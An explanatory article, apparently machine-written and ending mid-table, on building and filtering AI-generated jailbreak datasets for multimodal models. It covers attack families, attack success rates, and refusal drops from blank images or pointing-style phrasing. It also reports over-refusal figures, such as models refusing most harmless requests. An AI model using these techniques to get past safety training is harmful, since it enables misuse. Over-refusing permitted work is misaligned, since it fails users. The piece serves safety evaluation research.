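# Using AI tools to expand and filter data for jailbreak attacks on multimodal models

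## What is a multimodal jailbreak, and why does studying one take so much data?

A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as input. For example, a user can upload a photo of a broken bicycle and ask which part to replace. Developers train these models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with fraud or weapons. A jailbreak is an input designed to get that help anyway, and in a multimodal jailbreak, at least part of the attack is in the image, audio or video. The survey *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* by Mao, Cui and colleagues (2025) describes the attacker's task as searching all combinations of text, image and video for the one most likely to produce a chosen forbidden output.

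Researchers study multimodal jailbreaks to learn how easily models fail and to train models that fail less. This takes thousands of test cases, more than people can readily write by hand, so researchers now use other AI models for much of the writing, illustrating and sorting.

### How an image gets into a language model

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. Similar items get similar lists, which can be pictured as points close together. Images must also be turned into embeddings before the model can process them. In most current models, a separate network called the image encoder cuts the picture into small squares and computes an embedding for each. For example, *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) trained its models on images of 224 by 224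 pixels, which divide into 256 squares of 14 by 14 pixels.

A smaller network then converts the encoder's output into the format of the language model's embeddings. In Alibaba's open model Qwen3-VL, this network has two layers and compresses each block of four visual features into one token (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes how the earlier Qwen2.5-VL then places the image vectors in the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token".

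*Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs* (Zhu and Wu, 2026) contrasts models that attach an encoder to an existing language model with "native" models, which learn to handle pictures and words within one system. Brown and colleagues found that an encoder trained from scratch alongside the language model did as well as a pretrained one when both approaches used the same total computation, so attaching a pretrained encoder may become less common.

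For now many encoders descend from CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP has one encoder for images and one for text. Training pulls the embedding of a picture towards that of its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other pictures. The result, as Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, is a single embedding space for both, in which a program can compare a photograph directly with a sentence. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which depends on the angle between two embeddings *a* and *b*:

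$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, while (3, 4) and (4, −3) have a similarity of 0. Real embeddings hold hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same. Cosine similarity reflects topic much better than danger, so a warning about a crime and a request for help with it can have very similar embeddings.

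### What safety training covers

Models learn to refuse requests in later stages of training. In safety fine-tuning, developers train the model on sample requests paired with the answers they want. In preference training, people or other AI models compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model towards the better one. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys both methods. Companies also add safeguards around the finished model. OpenAI's *path to astra* lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers that screen for misuse, and detection after the fact. Researchers often test the model without the added safeguards, and the success rates they publish are then weak evidence of what a user could extract from the full product.

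Safety training works well against undisguised harmful requests. The testing platform *MUSE* (2026) sent 200 of them to several models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 93% of the requests as text and 96% as images, and Gemini 3 Flash refused 92% and 96%. The older GPT-4o refused 96% as text but only 71% as images. However, none of its valid answers to the images fully complied, and the refusal count left out replies that did not respond to the request.

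### Why images open further routes

*OmniSafeBench-MM* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025), a collection of attacks, defences and test data, gives the common explanation for why a model can fail to refuse dangerous content in a picture when it would refuse the same content in words. The connecting network feeds pictures into the language model's embedding space, but developers do most of their safety training on text. The *MUSE* figures suggest that developers of recent models have largely closed the crudest version of this gap.

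Refusals learned on one kind of task evidently carry over badly to another. *Visual Grounding Safety in Vision-Language Models* (2026) compares harmful requests phrased as questions about an image with harmful requests phrased as instructions to point to something in it. All five models tested refused the pointing version less often. On three sets of requests, the average refusal rate fell from 62.9% to 19.4%, from 75.9% to 16.7% and from 43.8% to 12.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most cautious of the five, dropped from 86.0% to 39.6% on the last of these sets.

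Even a blank image can change a model's behaviour. In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white picture to requests that didn't mention a picture. They tested 17 open models, some with reasoning mode both off and on, for a total of 22 settings. The white picture clearly shifted the willingness to refuse in 17 settings, making ten stricter and seven looser. With the picture attached, Qwen3-VL-2B refused 74.1% of harmless requests, up from 40.0%, and one version of LLaVA-1.5 refused 29.3% of harmful requests, down from 61.8%. Ordinary photographs had much the same effect. An experimenter who adds a harmful picture and sees refusals fall therefore has to test a blank picture too before attributing the drop to the harmful picture's content.

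Jia and colleagues sort the published attacks into five families. Single-modal white-box attacks require access to the model's internals and usually alter only the image. Cross-modal white-box attacks use the same access to alter image and text together. Structured visual-carrier attacks put the meaning of the request into the image in a form the model can read. Out-of-distribution attacks use inputs unlike those in the model's safety training. Hidden-risk attacks disguise the harmful intent or split it between text and image. The last three families also work on models that the attacker can only query, which include most commercial models. Without access to a model's internals, an attacker has to find what works by trial and error, which takes many samples.

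### What the data is for, and why people cannot write enough of it

Some of this data is for testing models. A test set should cover many kinds of harm and must have correct labels, but its cases don't need to be especially clever. Data for training attacks helps improve a program that writes jailbreaks, so each sample needs a record of whether it worked. Data for training defences goes into safety training or into guard models, the separate classifiers that screen a deployed model's inputs and outputs. This data has to include harmless requests that look suspicious, or the model learns to refuse innocent questions because they resemble harmful ones, a problem called over-refusal.

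One laboratory may need all of these at once. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), attacker models such as GPT-Red wrote the company's fixed set of jailbreak tests, and attacker models also generated training data for Astra's defences. Half the test prompts came from an attacker that had contributed nothing to that training data. Without this separation, a high refusal rate might mean only that Astra had learned to recognise one attacker's style.

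Hand-written data is scarce relative to these needs. Chen and colleagues list 2,912 entries for MHJ, a text dataset of jailbreak attempts that people wrote over several turns of conversation. Curated sets of single prompts, which need not be hand-written, are smaller, with 500 prompts in AdvBench and 200 in JailbreakBench. JailBreakV-28K, a multimodal set built largely by expansion, has 28,000 entries. Human attempts are still useful because, according to the survey, they expose weaknesses that automatically generated attacks miss.

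Studying multimodal jailbreaks takes a lot of data because each variable multiplies the number of test cases. Jia and colleagues distinguish 50 narrow risk categories and three ways of phrasing a request (as a question, an order or a statement), for 150 combinations. Ten requests for each would make 1,500, and running those through the eight query-only attacks in their comparison would produce 12,000 test cases for a single model, each with an image. Li and colleagues call systematic exploration by hand "infeasible" for this reason.

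Test sets also need replacing once models score too close to the top for the results to distinguish between them. OpenAI introduced harder test conversations, drawn from real use, after its earlier standard tests had become "relatively saturated".

### From one request to a labelled test case

Most data pipelines share the same few steps. A hypothetical model trained to refuse all help with baking chocolate cake can illustrate them without a dangerous example.

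| Step | Tool | What happens to the cake request |
|---|---|---|
| Seed request | A person, or a language model with a list of topics | The pipeline starts from "Tell me how to bake a chocolate cake." |
| Expansion | Language model | It writes fifty variants: a question about oven heat, an order to list the ingredients, a remark from someone who hopes to bake tonight. |
| Pairing with images | Language model, then image generator | The language model picks out "chocolate cake" as the key phrase, the generator draws one, and the picture joins a written question. |
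| Filtering | Embedding model, CLIP, classifier | The embedding model finds ten near-duplicates, CLIP flags a picture of a loaf of bread, and the classifier catches a variant that has drifted into the history of cocoa. |
| Labelling | Judge model | The model under test answers each remaining case, and the judge marks whether the answer really helps with baking. |

Jia and colleagues built their data in a similar way. People chose representative topics, and GPT-4o wrote the requests, with a DeepSeek model as a substitute where GPT-4o's output was unsatisfactory. A language model extracted the key phrases, and the image generator PixArt made the pictures.

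Mistakes in early steps carry through to the results, where they can be mistaken for facts about the model under test. If the filter misses the loaf of bread, the model talks about bread, the judge finds no help with cake, and the case is recorded as a successful defence. If the filter lets through the question about the history of cocoa, the model rightly answers it, and a careless judge records a jailbreak.

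### Counting successes

A judge model is usually a language model with written instructions for labelling requests or answers. People can also do the labelling, but they are slow, and programs that search for stock refusal phrases are crude. Zhang and colleagues had one open model sort every answer into direct refusal, indirect refusal or compliance. A second judge labelled 85,927 answers and agreed with the first on whether each was a refusal 95.3% of the time. This suggests the labels are consistent, but both judges could make the same mistakes.

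From the judge's labels comes the figure that most papers report, the attack success rate:

$$\text{attack success rate}=\frac{\text{test cases in which the judge finds harmful help}}{\text{all test cases}}$$

If a judge finds harmful help in 30 of 200 cases, the success rate is 15%. Small decisions about what to count change that rate. Jia and colleagues count an answer as a success only when it is harmful, does what the request asked and gives a fair amount of detail. If 12 of the 30 answers were too vague to meet that standard, the rate would fall to 9%. If the researcher instead kept all 30 but dropped 20 cases in which the model returned nothing, the rate would rise to 16.7%.

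The attack success rate also applies only to one attack on one model. In late 2025, Jia and colleagues measured a rate of 50.7% for a hidden-risk attack called MML against Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 7.5% against Claude Sonnet 4. Both models now have successors. Some developers publish refusal rates instead. On OpenAI's set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The attack success rates were therefore at most 8.5% and 41%, and may be lower because an answer that is not a refusal can still be useless to an attacker.

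The rate describes single attempts, so it also doesn't give the chance that a persistent attacker eventually succeeds. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. OpenAI therefore also reports how often Astra withstands every attack in a series of a given length.

Researchers also need many cases to measure the success rate precisely. With 5 successes in 50 cases, the measured rate is 10%, but the 95% margin of error is about 8 points either way, too wide to tell most models apart. With 150 successes in 1,500, the margin shrinks to about 1.5 points. These margins assume that the cases are independent, but fifty rewordings of the cake request are not, because a model that refuses one will probably refuse most of the others. At worst, 1,500 cases generated from thirty seed requests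 may hold little more information than the original thirty.

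## How are a few harmful requests expanded into thousands of test cases?

JailBreakV-28K, the 28,000-entry set mentioned above, is an example of large-scale expansion. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) built it in *JailBreakV* to test whether jailbreaks written for text-only models also work on multimodal ones. The attack success rates are outdated because the tested models, such as LLaVA-1.5, are old, but later projects still follow much the same expansion steps.

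### From 2,000 requests to 28,000 cases

The starting point is RedTeam-2K, a set of 2,000 seed requests. Luo and colleagues defined its scope by combining OpenAI's and Meta's usage policies with category labels from older datasets. The result was 16 policies, on topics ranging from malware and fraud to unlicensed professional advice.

The team collected requests for these policies from eight sources. Five were existing collections: AdvBench, BeaverTails, Anthropic's hh-rlhf and the question sets of two earlier jailbreak studies. The team created the other three, which supplied about 48.5% of the requests. It wrote some of these by hand, used a GPT model to rewrite others that were badly phrased, and had a GPT model generate the rest from scratch, mainly for policies that had few examples. The team told the model to mix questions with orders and to set some requests in real-life situations,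 so that the set would test more than one way of asking.

Luo and colleagues then ran the requests through several known text attacks, which reword a request or put other text around it, and kept the 5,000 resulting prompts that succeeded against the largest number of text-only models. They paired each prompt separately with four images, making 20,000 cases: a blank image, random noise, an ordinary photograph, and a picture generated from the prompt's keywords. A further 8,000 cases carry part of the request in the image, as written words, a generated picture, or both. There are four kinds of these images, and one of each kind for all 2,000 seeds would give 8,000.

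The first 20,000 cases therefore use only 5,000 different texts, and in three-quarters of those cases the picture is unrelated to the request. Luo and colleagues found that the choice of picture made little difference. The 5,000 texts also vary less than their number suggests. The paper's success rates for each kind of text attack and for all kinds combined are consistent only if more than nine-tenths of the prompts leave the seed request unchanged and add something around it. The addition is either one of 78 stock templates or a string found by a search program.

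### Why generated requests repeat themselves

A program that asks a language model to write a thousand requests will get many similar ones. The program samples each token from probabilities the model assigns, so if each call starts without a record of earlier outputs, the most likely ideas keep coming back. Keeping everything in one long conversation can also cause repetition. Luo and colleagues cite earlier work in which models became more likely to produce a sentence once it had already appeared in the text.

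Preference training seems to make the repetition worse. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) summarises evidence that people comparing two equally correct answers tend to favour the more typical one. A model trained on those choices learns to give typical answers. *Sample What You Say* (2026) describes related work in which instruction-trained models settled on a single answer when asked for a random draw. The problem grew with each stage of training after the first, although the same models could correctly describe the distribution they were asked to sample. However, the fine-tuning paper also found that outputs varied too much for some combinations of model and dataset.

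*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) measured repetition by asking 25 language models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. For 79% of model-question pairs, the average cosine similarity between the 50 answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82. Using several generators may therefore add less variety than a pipeline's designers expect.

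How bad this is depends on what a similarity of 0.8 means. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the measurement but argues that it exaggerates the problem. Pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same question had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8. Two answers to one question share a topic, a format and often a length, which brings their embeddings closer together. Some real repetition remained, since the pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often.

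Schaeffer and colleagues also collected 750 metaphors about time from 15 newer models, and 604 of them used a river. Most of the rest were a long tail of thieves, weavers, fires and trains. A generator of harmful requests may well repeat itself in the same way, producing requests about a few crimes often and many others rarely.

### Rejecting requests that are too similar

To limit repetition, Luo and colleagues added generated requests in rounds. In each round, the GPT model wrote a new batch, and an open embedding model, all-mpnet-base-v2, turned every request into an embedding. A program then rejected any new request whose cosine similarity to one already in the set was above a fixed limit, which the paper does not give. The rounds continued until hardly any new requests were accepted.

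The cake example shows why the yield falls. Suppose half of a generator's requests are about chocolate cake and the other half are spread evenly over fifty other cakes. If the filter recognises every repeat, a first round of 100 requests yields about 33 different cakes. A second round adds about 12 and a third about 4. By then almost every cake has appeared, so a team that follows this rule would soon stop.

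But this only means that one generator, under one set of instructions, has stopped producing new ideas. If it never writes about carrot cake, more rounds won't add it. It can also miss kinds of fraud or malware that it seldom writes about, so meeting the stopping rule is poor evidence that the test cases cover a policy well.

Varied instructions help somewhat. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five rewordings that asked for more original metaphors, and the embeddings of the answers spread out considerably. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% of the answers that could be classified to about 35%. But the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly. If the same is true of harmful requests, asking for a mix of questions and orders will get more requests past a similarity filter without adding as many new kinds of harm.

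To show that RedTeam-2K was varied, Luo and colleagues compared the average similarity between its requests with that of seven other datasets. RedTeam-2K had the lowest score, at 0.12, while HarmBench scored 0.19 and AdvBench had the highest score, at 0.33. The comparison favours RedTeam-2K a little, because the researchers had already used cosine similarity to decide which generated requests to keep.

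A larger weakness is that duplicates barely change an average over all pairs. Two thousand requests form 1,999,000 pairs. If the set held only 1,000 different requests, each appearing twice, half of it would be redundant, but only 1,000 pairs would be exact copies. Those pairs would raise the average by less than 0.0005, and the score would still round to 0.12. The average mostly reflects how many unrelated topics a set contains.

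Measuring how similar each request is to its nearest neighbour is more informative. *Intent Laundering* (Golchin and Wetter, 2026) did this for AdvBench and HarmBench, counting a request as duplicated if at least one other request reached a given similarity. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests had a near-identical partner. At 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at 0.85, but this was still over four times the rate in a matching sample of mathematics problems.

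Any similarity threshold will remove some distinct requests and keep some redundant ones. "Tell me how to bake a chocolate cake" and "Tell me how to bake a carrot cake" share nearly all their words, so a strict filter may discard one. Some of AdvBench's apparent duplicates could likewise be requests about different crimes in the same sentence pattern. A question about the oven temperature for a cocoa sponge may pass the filter, even though it tests much the same refusal as the chocolate cake request. Schaeffer and colleagues found that cosine similarity only modestly predicts whether two answers express the same idea, so a careful pipeline would have someone read a sample of the pairs on either side of the threshold.

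### How much information multiplied cases carry

Removing near-duplicates from the seeds doesn't remove the copies that expansion later creates on purpose. One prompt paired with four images does not make four independent cases, and the same problem applies to the fifty rewordings of the cake request. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats this as a general problem with test questions that come in groups, such as several questions about one passage or one question in many languages.

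Statisticians describe the resulting loss of information with a number called the design effect. Let *m* be the number of cases in each group, and let *r* be the correlation between outcomes in the same group. If *r* is 0, cases in a group are no more alike than any others, and if *r* is 1, they always succeed or fail together. The average of *m* independent outcomes has a variance of σ²/*m*, where σ² is the variance of one outcome. With correlated outcomes, each of the *m*(*m* − 1) ordered pairs in the group adds a covariance of *r*σ² to the variance of the sum, and the variance of the average becomes

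$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\bigl(1+(m-1)r\bigr)$$

The factor in brackets is the design effect. Dividing the number of cases by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative.

For the 20,000 text-based cases in JailBreakV-28K, *m* is 4, because each prompt appears with four images. With an assumed correlation of 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.9 = 3.7, so the 20,000 cases provide about as much information as 5,400 independent cases. Luo and colleagues report similar average success rates for each type of image, but these averages don't show whether the same prompts succeeded each time.

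Groups of four may also be too small. The 5,000 prompts come from at most 2,000 seed requests, so each seed produces at least ten of the 20,000 cases on average. The table below gives the effective sample size for grouping by prompt and by seed.

| Assumed correlation | Grouped by prompt (*m* = 4) | Grouped by seed request (*m* = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 0.1 | 15,400 | 10,500 |
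| 0.5 | 8,000 | 3,600 |
| 0.9 | 5,400 | 2,200 |

Even a weak correlation matters in large groups. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) gives an example with 25 prompts per template and a correlation of just 0.1, where the effective sample size is about 29% of the nominal one. It also warns that the effective sample size is an approximation and shouldn't be used in other formulas as if it were exact.

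A sample of 5,400 cases is still enough to estimate a single overall success rate. If half the attacks succeed, the 95% margin of error grows from 0.7 percentage points with 20,000 cases to 1.3 with 5,400. The loss matters more when researchers divide the results into categories. If the cases were spread evenly over 16 policies, the number per policy would fall from 1,250 to about 338, and the margin for each would grow from 2.8 to 5.3 points. Many apparent differences between policies would then be too small to distinguish from noise.

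Researchers who have the individual results can estimate the correlation from the data instead of guessing it. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* recommends clustered standard errors, which account for how far outcomes in the same group move together. For an expanded jailbreak set, the natural group is all the test cases generated from one seed request. Grouping by seed alone would miss the correlation between test cases that share a template but come from different seeds.

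Correlation between cases is useful for comparisons. A researcher testing whether noise works better than a blank image should use the same prompts with both, so that differences between prompts cancel out. At a correlation of 0.9, the comparison has a tenth of the variance it would have with two separate sets of prompts. Multiplied cases are therefore good for comparing versions of a prompt, but they give poor estimates of how often a model fails in general.

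### Two other ways to multiply requests

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) used a simpler pipeline for *MM-SafetyBench*, in which GPT-4 wrote almost all of the text. They asked it for questions in 13 scenarios, in several batches because of its length limit. They then removed questions that meant nearly the same as others, asked GPT-4 to answer the rest, and discarded those it answered precisely. This left 1,680 questions.

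For each question, GPT-4 picked out the key phrase, and the pipeline made three images of it: a picture generated by Stable Diffusion, the phrase in black letters on white, and a combination of the two. The team reworded each question to refer to the image instead of using the key phrase. This turned 1,680 questions into 5,040 text-image pairs. The scenarios range from 44 questions on malware to 167 on financial advice, and Liu and colleagues noticed that certain keywords recurred in the questions on fraud and privacy.

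*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to sound and video. It took 972 seeds from five existing sets, including 152 from MM-SafetyBench, and turned each into text with a key phrase. It then produced 24 versions of each seed, using text, images, video and speech alone or in combination, for a total of 23,328 cases. Written words in an image and computer-generated speech are easy to produce accurately. Before any corrections, a program that read the written words or transcribed the speech found an exact match for at least 95% of the items in each format.

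Generated images and videos were less reliable. Two AI models checked whether each one showed what the key phrase described, and in the first round both models accepted only 80.6% of the images and 73.5% of the videos. The most common fault was a missing object, followed by a related but wrong one. A second attempt with new descriptions raised the totals to 96.4% and 93.7%, and three people settled the remaining 96 cases.

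Pan and colleagues made their versions parallel on purpose, to see whether a model treats the same request alike in every format. Their design suits that question for the reason given above. As a sample of harmful requests, though, the set is much smaller than it looks. If each of *k* seeds appears in *m* versions, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{km}{1+(m-1)r}$$

As *m* grows, this approaches but never exceeds *k*/*r*. With a correlation of 0.5, 972 seeds are worth at most 1,944 independent cases, however many versions each seed has. The next table applies the same assumed correlation to all three sets.

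| Test set | Seed requests | Cases per seed | Total cases | Effective sample size if *r* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | 1,680 | 3 | 5,040 | 2,500 |
| JailBreakV-28K | 2,000 | 14 on average | 28,000 | 3,700 |
| Omni-SafetyBench | 972 | 24 | 23,328 | 1,900 |

The last column is only an illustration, because the true correlations surely differ between the sets. Omni-SafetyBench has over four times as many cases as MM-SafetyBench, but under the column's assumption it provides less information about how a model treats harmful requests in general.

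### Faults in the seed requests

Expansion also copies a seed's flaws. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) reviewed the requests in earlier sets and found that those written by language models tended to be repetitive, badly posed, unanswerable or not actually forbidden. Each of these flaws distorts the attack success rate differently.

Duplicate requests give one topic too much weight. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among the 520 in AdvBench. A developer who trains a model to refuse just bomb-making requests improves the model's score by almost five percentage points.

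No attack can make a model give harmful help with an unanswerable request. One generated question asks whether the user has cancer based on symptoms it never lists. A judge may record the reply as a failed attack, or mistake general remarks about cancer for a success. People also write unanswerable requests. For example, a set called MasterKey includes requests for classified information that a model presumably never saw in training.

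Harmless requests in a test set raise the measured success rate of attacks. Suppose 100 of 1,000 requests are harmless, the model rightly answers them all, and the judge counts every answer as a success. If the model also gives harmful help with 5% of the other 900, the measured rate is 14.5%. Souly and colleagues give the example of a question that GPT-4 readily answered about cannabis, which is legal in many places.

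Mild requests can greatly affect a benchmark's results, as MM-SafetyBench shows. Five of its 13 scenarios cover political lobbying, government decisions, and legal, financial and health advice. Without any image, the smaller version of LLaVA-1.5 already "failed" on 79% to 95% of these questions, and the larger version on 85% to 97%. In the other eight scenarios, such as fraud and hate speech, the smaller model's rates ranged from 3% to 26%. Its published average of 41% is not typical of either group, because it combines about 88% for the five mild scenarios with about 11% for the rest. Two years later, Pan and colleagues chose seeds in eight categories that matched the other eight scenarios, leaving out the mild five.

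For the same LLaVA model, the attack success rate on health advice was 1.7% in JailBreakV-28K. In MM-SafetyBench, it was 91% without an image and at least 99% with one. The requests and attacks differ, but such a wide gap suggests that the two projects disagreed about whether ordinary health advice is harmful, so neither number is much evidence of how safe the model is.

Finally, a generator with safety training may refuse to write about the gravest harms, or may write something milder, which would leave the set with the fewest test cases for those harms. This is an inference, and no one seems to have measured the effect, but *Beyond Text* (Kumar, Jena and colleagues, 2025) reports that automated pipelines often cover harm categories poorly, and part of its own text came from a model without safety training. The quality check in MM-SafetyBench could also have removed harmful requests, because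 it discarded any question that GPT-4 answered precisely, including any that GPT-4 should have refused. Teams could find some of these gaps by recording how often the generator refuses in each category.

### Smaller sets with more checking

Some researchers responded by collecting fewer requests under stricter rules. Souly and colleagues assembled 313 requests for their set, StrongREJECT, with at least 50 in each of six categories, and about 70% were new. The team checked that every request was distinct, that current models from the main developers refused it, and that it had a factual answer that a person with internet access could write up within an hour. The last rule makes answers easy to grade and keeps dangerous secrets out of the data, but it also excludes harms that depend on rare expertise.

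In *JailbreakBench*, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024) likewise complained that many existing sets contained duplicates and requests that no model could fulfil. Their set has 100 unique harmful behaviours in ten categories, all achievable in writing, and 55 of them are original. Each is paired with a harmless request on the same topic to help identify models that refuse by topic alone. Llama-2 refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna, an open model with weaker safety training, refused 9%. Both models date from 2023, and the set covers text only.

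*MME-Safety* (Shi, Lyu et al., 2026) labels each test case for multimodal models by type of risk, severity, and how well the text and the image each hide the harm. With labels like these, researchers can report results for mild and severe requests separately instead of combining them in one average like the 41% above.

Careful checking limits how many requests a dataset can include, and small datasets give imprecise estimates of attack success rates. If half the attacks succeed, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points with 100 independent requests and 5.5 points with 313. JailbreakBench, which has 100 requests, is therefore large enough to distinguish a model that fails 50% of the time from one that fails 10% of the time, but not from one that fails 55% of the time.

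The curated sets also draw partly on the older ones. AdvBench supplied 18% of the harmful behaviours in JailbreakBench and about 10% of the requests in StrongREJECT, and is one of the eight sources of RedTeam-2K. A model whose developers trained it on AdvBench would have an advantage on all three.

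## How do automated filters decide which samples to keep?

Expansion produces far more samples than a test needs, and many are duplicates, off topic or too easy. VLSafetyBencher, an automated filtering system that appeared in January 2026, for example, starts with about 300,000 images and ends with 4,000 image-question pairs.

Four agents expand and filter the data. Each is a language model (DeepSeek-V3) that writes and runs code with a fixed set of tools. The preprocessing agent removes unusable images. The generation agent uses an open model, Gemma-3-12B, to write harmful questions about the remaining images. The augmentation agent alters the samples so that models are less likely to refuse them, and the selection agent picks the final set.

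### Cleaning with rules and with CLIP

The filters that take the least computation are fixed rules. *SafetyFlow* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2025), a text-only forerunner of VLSafetyBencher, started with two million harmful texts and dropped every sentence shorter than 24 characters. This rule would remove "How do I bake a cake?", a complete request of 21 characters. It is stricter in Chinese, one of the eight languages the pipeline kept, because a Chinese sentence of 20 characters can contain a lot of information.

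The pipeline then removed texts whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.75. The team set this limit by hand because the agent usually chose 0.9, which let through too many near-copies. When Zhu and colleagues removed similar samples from four existing safety benchmarks, they found that about 30% of the samples in three of them and 40% in the fourth were redundant. Some of the removed samples may have been distinct requests, as with any similarity limit.

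Images need another kind of filter. VLSafetyBencher's first rough pass follows the method in *SPA-VL* (2024). Zhang, Chen and colleagues wrote six search phrases for each of 53 narrow categories of harm, then searched LAION-5B, a public collection of billions of captioned web images, for the pictures whose CLIP embeddings were closest to each phrase.

Searching for images with unsafe phrases also returns many harmless ones. For *UnsafeBench*, Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) searched LAION-5B and a gallery of AI-generated pictures with 158 phrases for unsafe content. Of the 12,932 images they retrieved, they judged 4,048 (31%) unsafe and 6,098 safe, and could not classify the rest. A team therefore can't assume that an image is unsafe because it matched an unsafe phrase. A harmless image can still be useful in jailbreak data, because the danger may lie in the combination of image and question.

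Classifiers can check the pictures afterwards, but they catch some harms better than others. Qu and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a classifier flags most unsafe images and few safe ones. The average score was close to 0.8 for sexual and shocking images but below 0.6 for hate, harassment and self-harm. A pipeline that keeps only flagged images could therefore end up with too few test cases about hate. Some classifiers trained on real photographs also did worse on AI-generated pictures, which many pipelines use.

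Filtering with CLIP can also skew which people appear in a dataset. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) audited a CLIP filter on DataComp, a large pool of image-text pairs for training models. The filter removed data linked to some demographic groups at higher rates, which widened existing gaps in representation. It was meant to remove low-quality pairs, not to find harmful ones, so a similar skew in safety data is plausible but unproven.

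In VLSafetyBencher, the preprocessing agent's cleaning mostly saves time. Without that agent, the quality measures hardly changed, but building the benchmark took at least 14 days instead of 7.6. The selection agent evidently rejects most of the same poor samples later, but takes much longer to do so.

### How the selection agent scores a sample

The selection agent rates each sample on separability, harmfulness and diversity. Separability depends on *p*, the share of models that respond harmfully to the sample:

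$$C_{\text{sep}}=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is the entropy of *p*, which measures how hard it is to predict whether a given model will respond harmfully. It is 0 when all models behave alike and peaks at 1 when exactly half respond harmfully.

Harmfulness is the average verdict of three judges, where each verdict *v* runs from 0 for harmless to 1 for harmful:

$$C_{\text{harm}}=\frac{v_1+v_2+v_3}{3}$$

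All three judges are guard models. Two belong to Meta's Llama Guard 3 line and may miss the same cases, so the average is less reliable than it would be with three independent judges.

Diversity depends on the samples already chosen. It is higher for a sample *s* from a category that the chosen set *S* still lacks, and for one whose CLIP embedding lies far from those in *S*:

$$C_{\text{div}}(s,S)=\text{category balance}(s,S)+\text{embedding distance}(s,S)$$

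The total score is a weighted sum:

$$C=0.5\,C_{\text{sep}}+0.3\,C_{\text{harm}}+0.2\,C_{\text{div}}$$

The developers found these weights by trying a range of combinations. At each step, the agent adds the sample with the highest total score to the set, then recalculates the scores. It stops when the set has 4,000 samples.

Suppose a sample has a diversity of 0.8 and a harmfulness equal to the share of models that respond harmfully. If half the models respond harmfully, its separability is 1 and its score is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.81. If 90% do, its separability is 0.469 and its score is about 0.66. The table gives the scores for other shares.

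| Share of models that respond harmfully | Separability | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| 60% | 0.97 | 0.83 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.66 |
| 100% | 0 | 0.46 |

A sample that beats 90% of models gains 0.12 for harmfulness over one that beats 50%, but loses 0.27 for separability. Diversity could hardly make up the difference, because the 90% sample's diversity would have to be about 0.73 higher.

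The agent's main purpose is to tell models apart, so it gives the highest scores to samples that jailbreak about 60% of them. A sample that jailbreaks every model raises all their attack success rates equally, which doesn't help distinguish them. It scores barely more than a sample that works on one model in ten, so the agent may well discard it, even though it reveals a more serious problem.

Selecting test items by disagreement can also shorten ordinary benchmarks. *DISCO* (2025) keeps the questions on which a group of models disagree most. One of its measures of disagreement, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is the entropy of the models' average prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. If each model either definitely fails or definitely doesn't, the individual entropies are zero and the measure is identical to VLSafetyBencher's separability. However, DISCO chooses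 questions in order to predict a model's score on the whole benchmark, while VLSafetyBencher's attack success rates on its chosen samples don't estimate how often a model would fail on the unfiltered pool.

Separability also ignores which models fail. Suppose models A and B fail one sample, while C and D fail another. Both samples get the maximum separability of 1, but across the two samples all four models have the same 50% success rate. If A and B had failed both samples, the separability scores would be the same, but the two pairs' success rates would be as far apart as possible. A vague question can also score highly if the judges label its answers almost at random.

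### Telling models apart or eliciting harm

The two aims conflict once attacks are strong enough. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) measured this conflict for text-only attacks in *Jailbreak Distillation*. They generated a large pool of prompts, used four small open models to select 500 of them by several methods, and tested each selection on ten other models. They measured separability as the share of model pairs whose attack success rates had non-overlapping 95% confidence intervals.

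| How the 500 prompts were chosen | Average attack success | Pairs of models told apart | Seed requests covered |
|---|---|---|---|
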